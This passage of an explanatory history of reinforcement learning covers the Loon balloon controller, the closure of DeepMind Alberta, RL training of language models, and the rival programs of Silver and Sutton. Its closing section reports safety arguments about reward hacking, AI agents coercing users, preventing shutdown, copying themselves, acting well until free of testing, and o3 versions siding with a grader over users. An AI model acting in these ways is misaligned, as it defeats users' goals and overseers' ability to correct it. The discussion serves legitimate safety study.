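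After a first trial over Peru in July 2019, the team tested the controller over the equatorial Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. According to a summary by the blogger tkukurin (2020), *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, the balloons stayed in range 79% of the time, against 72% with StationSeeker, and used an average of 29 watts while in range, against 33. When a balloon drifted 50 to 100 km away, the new controller used more power than StationSeeker (55 watts against 39) but brought it back in 3.3 hours instead of 5. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the center and overshoot, while the learned controller often stayed near the edge.

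Candido writes that StationSeeker was known to perform superbly at this location, so the comparison was demanding. But the location also suited balloons in general. Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, called the result a big advance for real-world uses of reinforcement learning, but noted that the necessary variety of winds is less reliable away from the equator. Unusual disturbances during the test probably helped too.

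Loon began using the controller regularly, including on balloons over Kenya, as Axios reported in *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020). Loon shut down in 2021, and the next year Google released an open simulator of the task. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) presented the simulator as a new benchmark in the tradition of the Atari software.

Outsiders later used the simulator to check one of the study's stronger claims, that the difficulties of the task "rule out the use of conventional control techniques". In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a controller that needs no training. It plans the balloon's path 12 hours ahead, follows the plan for 72 minutes and then makes a new one. Over 10,000 simulated flights, it kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time,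 against 31.8% for Google's controller, with the same information about the wind. It needed about 120 times as much computing time per decision, but still only 0.13 seconds. Google's controller did better only when forecast errors exceeded about three times their normal size.

In the Pacific, reinforcement learning beat a controller that experts had built by hand. That result stands because nobody has flown the planning controller against Google's controller. But the claim that no conventional method could do the job now looks wrong, at least in simulation.

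### DeepMind Alberta

In July 2017, while Bellemare was settling in at Google Brain, DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton, its first outside the United Kingdom. Sutton, Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, who works on artificial limbs that learn to predict their user's movements, led the office. All three kept their professorships. DeepMind also hired Adam White, who returned to Canada for the job, and six researchers who had written the DeepStack paper with Bowling. DeepStack was a University of Alberta program that played Texas hold'em poker better than most professionals. Hemmadi reports that this team of ten later grew to 27.

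Some of the new staff had left Edmonton or were about to. Brian Tanner, who had turned down Silver's offer in 2012, sold his business and moved back for what he calls a "second shot at a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity". Finbarr Timbers, a data scientist from Edmonton, had been applying for jobs in Silicon Valley. By July 2022, almost 75% of the team had a strong link to the university, according to a university vice-president who spoke at the office's fifth anniversary (Taproot Edmonton, *DeepMind celebrates five years in Edmonton*).

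The groups under Sutton did basic research on reinforcement learning, and those under Bowling worked on programs that could master more kinds of games. According to Tanner, London concentrated on larger applications that needed enormous computing power, while Edmonton worked on ideas at an earlier stage. One example is the doctoral work of Sutton's student Abhishek Naik on programs that keep learning for as long as they run. To test his algorithms, he and DeepMind engineers, including Tanner, built an open-source collection of tasks that never end. Atari games are a poor test of such programs because they stop when the player loses.

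In many ways the office resembled a university laboratory with better resources. Former staff recall having more computing power and more experienced colleagues than in academic labs. DeepMind did not ask Sutton to find commercial uses for his work. In 2021 he called it "absolutely basic, fundamental research" and said that both DeepMind and Alphabet saw it the same way, according to *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future* (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023).

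This freedom did not give him much influence over the rest of the company. Sutton wanted DeepMind to focus on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning for as long as people use it. Most AI systems learn in the laboratory and then stop. "We don't have learning systems; we have learned systems," he said in the same 2021 interview. He later told Hemmadi that he could not persuade DeepMind's senior leaders to work on the problem, and that the company was too busy chasing "the hype and the buzz" to do careful science. These complaints, made after the office had closed, are harsher than his 2021 remarks, but the two accounts are compatible because a company can leave a researcher alone without adopting his program.

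### The closure in January 2023

In January 2023, as Alphabet was cutting about 12,000 jobs, DeepMind announced that it would close the office. On the Friday she defended her Alberta doctorate, research scientist Alex Kearney learned that changes were coming, and by the following Monday she had lost her job. Snyder reported in *Alphabet closure of DeepMind Alberta marks setback for province's AI sector* (2023) that DeepMind offered researchers and engineers places at other offices but laid off the remaining staff.

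In a statement quoted in Global News' *DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton* (2023), the company said it was closing the office because Edmonton was the only international site that DeepMind managed itself, which made it "far more resource-intensive to operate". DeepMind's offices in Montréal and Toronto were in Google buildings and stayed open.

Outside observers linked the closure to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Snyder and Hemmadi suggested that Google urgently needed products based on large language models and may no longer have considered Edmonton's basic research vital. Cam Linke, the head of Amii, thought this was possible but stressed that he was speculating. The explanation fits the office's work, which had not included language models, and Tanner recalls that many researchers there were skeptical of ChatGPT. Tanner had drafted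 a proposal to study how much reinforcement learning could improve language models, but the office closed before the project began. Leading AI companies have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training language models.

The cost of the building explains why DeepMind closed its Edmonton office rather than another Canadian one, but not why it was no longer willing to pay. Pressure to work on language models could be the reason, though DeepMind's offer to keep the researchers suggests that it still valued them. The team had celebrated its anniversary in a newly completed office only six months earlier, so the decision to close was probably quite recent. No public document establishes DeepMind's reasons.

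Sutton left Google rather than move. In an interview for *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind* (Snyder, 2023), he said the closure was "really worse for them than it is for us" and that at DeepMind "we weren't entirely our own masters". He intended to concentrate on the Alberta Plan, a research program on continual learning that he had published with Bowling and Pilarski in 2022.

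### Where the staff went

Almost all the former staff were still in Edmonton in September 2025, according to Hemmadi. Kearney, Tanner and two colleagues founded Artificial Agency in March 2023 to make AI tools for game developers. Its software controls characters and can change a game's events in response to what players do. By 2025 the company had raised US$16 million and employed 25 people, nearly as many as DeepMind Alberta had at its peak.

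Adam White and Alden Christianson, who had both worked at DeepMind, started RL Core with Martha White, a University of Alberta professor, in October 2023. The company uses reinforcement learning to run water treatment plants with less power and fewer chemicals. The Whites had begun this work at Amii before DeepMind left Edmonton.

Sony AI hired several former staff for a small research group in Alberta. Timbers went to Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, where he applies reinforcement learning to language models. Naik joined Canada's National Research Council to work toward space rovers that learn as they explore. Amii and the university hired others. Machado was an assistant professor at the university by January 2024, when he wrote *Marlos C. Machado at Jasper Dark Sky Festival* about a talk on the Loon balloons. At least one person returned to DeepMind, a co-founder of Artificial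 Agency who left the start-up in 2025 for the Montréal office.

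## New companies and the dispute over language models, 2023 to 2026

When DeepMind closed its Edmonton office in January 2023, OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers use reinforcement learning in the next stage, post-training, to make useful answers more likely.

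### From human ratings to checkable answers

A Go program gets its reward from the result of the game, but many tasks have no such score. For these, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person looks at two samples of behavior, A and B, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, gives each sample a score r and predicts the person's choice:

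P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73%. The team adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made, then uses the network's scores as the reward for an RL program.

OpenAI applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Their training increases

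r − β log(π / π₀)

where π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model has only learned from answers like those people rated. Without it, training can push the language model toward odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Mathematics and code allow a simpler reward, because a program can check the final answer or run the code. OpenAI used RL to train o1, a model released in September 2024 that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward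 is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. One version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on an American high-school mathematics competition without seeing any worked solutions after pretraining.

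Little of this came from Edmonton. Christiano and John Schulman, who led the development of OpenAI's learning algorithm, had both trained at Berkeley. Christiano's team ran some of its tests on the Atari games in the Edmonton software. Its paper cites about ten earlier works on learning from human judgments, including a 2011 study by Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues in which a person trained the controller of an artificial arm by giving it rewards. OpenAI's algorithm and DeepSeek's version of it are policy gradient methods, which Sutton had worked on at AT&T. DeepSeek's version does not use a value function, which researchers in Edmonton had considered essential to efficient learning.

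Tanner's proposal at DeepMind Alberta might have given Edmonton a larger role in this work. A project begun in early 2023 would have been too late to pioneer training on human ratings, but it would have started more than a year before o1 came out. According to Hemmadi, many researchers at the office thought that generative systems just regurgitated their training material. Timbers, who also worked there, is now lead research engineer at Ai2. A 2024 paper from Ai2, which he did not co-write, introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", now the usual name for training on checkable answers. Timbers told Hemmadi he wanted to work on whatever was "most useful or most promising", which for now meant generative AI.

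Bellemare left Google and co-founded Reliant AI in Montréal, where he is chief scientific officer. Reliant makes AI tools for pharmaceutical companies. Machado has stayed in university research as a professor in Edmonton. Unlike Silver and Sutton, neither has tried to build a rival to language models.

### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton made their case together in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI into three eras: simulation, which includes AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof. AlphaProof is a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language, so that a computer can check each step. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports that Silver coordinated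 the project and that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents, unlike chatbots, to learn from one long stream of experience, perhaps lasting years, instead of separate conversations. These agents would act on the world directly, through software or machines. Their reward would come from measured results, such as an exam score or a drop in energy use, instead of a person's opinion of their plans. They might also reason in ways that do not resemble human language. Silver and Sutton complain that training on human ratings "bypassed core RL concepts", including value functions and exploration.

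Their leading example, AlphaProof, also learned from human work. By their own account, it began with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. This supports the claim that experience can greatly extend what a program learns from people, but it is weaker evidence that a program could learn without human examples.

### Ineffable Intelligence

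Silver left DeepMind in January 2026, after a sabbatical, to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn's *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026) reports that he had co-authored the first paper on Gemini, Google's family of language models. In April the company announced seed funding of $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) lists Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the investors. Silver has promised to give away everything he makes from his shares. He said the world needed a place where "the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish", which suggests he no longer saw DeepMind as that place.

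Ineffable Intelligence plans to build a "superlearner" that starts without pretraining or human data and discovers everything from motor skills to mathematics by acting in simulated worlds. Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, suggest in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the superlearner could rediscover language and derive the laws of physics. Such a system creates its training data by acting, so it must act, observe, score and update in a tight loop. NVIDIA engineers are working with the company on hardware and software for this. In June, PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) announced that Google will supply a large cluster of NVIDIA chips.

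The announcements concern money, computers and staff, so the case for the method still depends on Silver's earlier programs. AlphaGo Master, which still learned from human games, had an Elo rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero, which learned purely from self-play, reached 5,185 with a larger network, so dropping the human games can explain at most about 330 points of improvement. Huang and Lin therefore give self-play too much credit in writing that AlphaGo's rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 when Silver's team removed human games and relied purely on self-play.

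The company has one modest link to Edmonton besides Silver. Flying Fish, a Seattle investment firm, was among its first investors. The firm opened an Edmonton office in 2022 and advised former DeepMind Alberta staff on start-ups. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Heather Gorham, a partner at Flying Fish, was one of six "cofounders" who had joined Silver by September. Four of the others had worked with him at DeepMind.

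### Oak Lab and the Alberta Plan

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, left DeepMind and later joined Keen Technologies, which the video game programmer John Carmack had founded to pursue general AI. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen with Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student in Edmonton, to found Oak Lab. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The founders' long-term goal is an agent that has a trillion adjustable numbers and can learn and plan on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

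Their work continues the Alberta Plan, which has 12 steps and might take a decade. Hemmadi found Sutton still on the first step in September 2025, designing better basic units for networks that learn continually. The plan's eleventh step is an agent design named Oak.

Ordinary neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn when they are trained on one task after another. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues in Edmonton studied this problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). In one experiment, they trained a network on thousands of image tasks in a row, each of which required it to tell two kinds of object apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers, even though the tasks had not become harder.

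Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running measure of each hidden unit's usefulness, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer. It occasionally resets one of the least useful units, giving it random incoming weights so it can detect something new, and outgoing weights of zero so the reset does not suddenly disturb the rest of the network. New units are protected from resetting for a while, because their low usefulness scores would otherwise cause them to be reset first. With this change, the network kept learning well over thousands of tasks.

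In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". The 2024 experiments do not establish this, because they tested whether networks could still learn new tasks, which is a different problem.

### Can a simulator be large enough?

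Sutton and Javed disagree with Silver about where an agent should get its experience. Silver's company, Ineffable, needs simulators good enough for agents to learn science from, while Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep correcting its approximations as its circumstances change. A simulator is also an approximation, and an agent trained in one may learn the simulator's mistakes.

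Earlier projects provide some evidence for each side. Silver's Go programs could simulate the game perfectly from its rules. Loon's balloon controller trained on simulated winds and still worked over the Pacific, though its simulator only had to cover one narrow task. Nobody has simulated the world in enough detail for an agent to rediscover human language or physics.

But real experience is slow and expensive to gather. The balloon controller's simulated training would have taken a single real balloon more than a thousand years. According to Harris, the physicist Kyle Cranmer said at a 2025 panel with Silver that RL works well when a program can run many experiments quickly and almost for free, but that experiments on physical systems take time and money. Another physicist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, said that an agent learning to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron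 Collider could melt the beam pipe with a single mistake.

Oak Lab's algorithms therefore need to learn far more from each hour of experience. One of the usual ways to do this is to store data and replay it, as DQN does, but Oak Lab's do neither, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). This saves memory and power but makes the problem harder. The objection to simulators seems right for an agent that is supposed to learn about everything, but those who make it have not yet offered a practical substitute.

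### Two readings of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) supports both sides of the argument over language models. He wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that this helped at first but was eventually outperformed by search and learning, general methods that improve with more computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

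People who build language models can reasonably cite Sutton's essay in support of their work, since they replaced decades of hand-written grammar with one general method and enormous computing power. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* also connects the essay's lesson to the newer reasoning models, which learn partly by RL. But Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models do exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them once the supply of text ran out.

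The disagreement is over whether human text counts as built-in knowledge or just data. The examples in the essay do not settle this. A model can learn from text and then use RL to revise what it learned, unlike a chess program, whose rules change only when somebody rewrites them. Training on checkable answers fits the lesson well because more computation yields more attempts to learn from, but it usually starts with a model full of human knowledge.

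### Silver's claim and the mathematics of 2026

According to Kahn, Silver said in an April 2025 podcast that language models were powerful but constrained by human knowledge. A year later, he told NVIDIA that researchers had largely solved "the easier problem of AI", which was building systems that know what people already know, and that the harder problem was discovering new knowledge.

Models that began with human text then made major discoveries. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and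 Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof-checking software, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No person had known how to prove these results, so systems that start from human knowledge can go beyond it.

A narrower version of Silver's claim can still be defended, because Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models with reinforcement learning, so these results do not show what a model could do by imitating text alone. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof that no person would have thought of. Kahn illustrates the difference between human ratings and automatic checking with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert commentators took for a mistake. If people had rated the program's moves, they might have trained it not to play that one. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid,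 but there is no equivalent test for a medical treatment or a government policy.

The discoveries weaken the case for learning without human data. Silver's programs showed that this approach works in games with known rules, but in mathematics, models that first learned from human data have achieved more than any that did not.

### Rewards that teach the wrong goal

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies RL agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of powerful AI. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) objects to their plan for controlling these agents. If a user asks for help getting fit, and the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, an agent could increase its reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise and prevent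 anyone from switching it off.

Even a well-chosen reward may not be enough. An agent that plans ahead judges its options using a value function it learned from past rewards, and that function may be wrong about situations the agent has never met. Normally the next reward corrects the mistake, but if the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or change its own reward, the correction comes too late.

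Silver and Sutton had anticipated part of this. They proposed that a neural network calculate the reward by combining measurements from the world to suit the user's goal. If the user became unhappy with the results, their feedback would change how the measurements were combined. Silver gave the example of an agent told to make paperclips, which would change course once its activities began to distress people. He said that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

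Byrnes replies that the agent could also raise its reward by manipulating or coercing the person who gives the feedback. Choosing among many possible rewards does not help if each is dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough. This argument is persuasive for very capable agents, but it assumes that the feedback arrives too late or that the agent can control it. Developers already adjust the rewards of weaker agents in roughly this way, and Byrnes accepts that this will keep working for a while.

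Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that another safeguard is to watch how agents behave in simulation. An agent that misbehaves there can do less damage, and its developers can change it before giving it more power. Byrnes had already argued that this kind of testing fails once an agent can foresee that its developers will correct it, because it then has a reason to behave well until it is free. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), by Lightspeed, one of Ineffable's main investors, praises Silver's careful attitude to safety but names no method.

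Ineffable's refusal to use human data makes the objection more serious. Byrnes thinks people can take some comfort when today's language models seem kind, because the models get much of their behavior from human writing. An agent that learned only from rewards in a simulated world would not get its behavior from human writing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides some direct evidence of what RL teaches. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. In the comments on his post, Byrnes had expected companies to fix o3's dishonesty soon and without new ideas. The study does not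 prove him wrong, because this run left out safety training, but it shows that RL by itself can push a model toward whatever earns reward.

This finding is a problem for adjustable rewards, which work as intended only while the network that calculates the reward favors what the user wants. But the study concerns a language model, not an agent trained from scratch, and siding with a grader is very different from taking control of one. The finding also suggests that Silver's simulations would have to include cases where the grader rewards something the user does not want, because an agent that tries to satisfy its grader will appear well behaved in any test where good behavior earns the reward.
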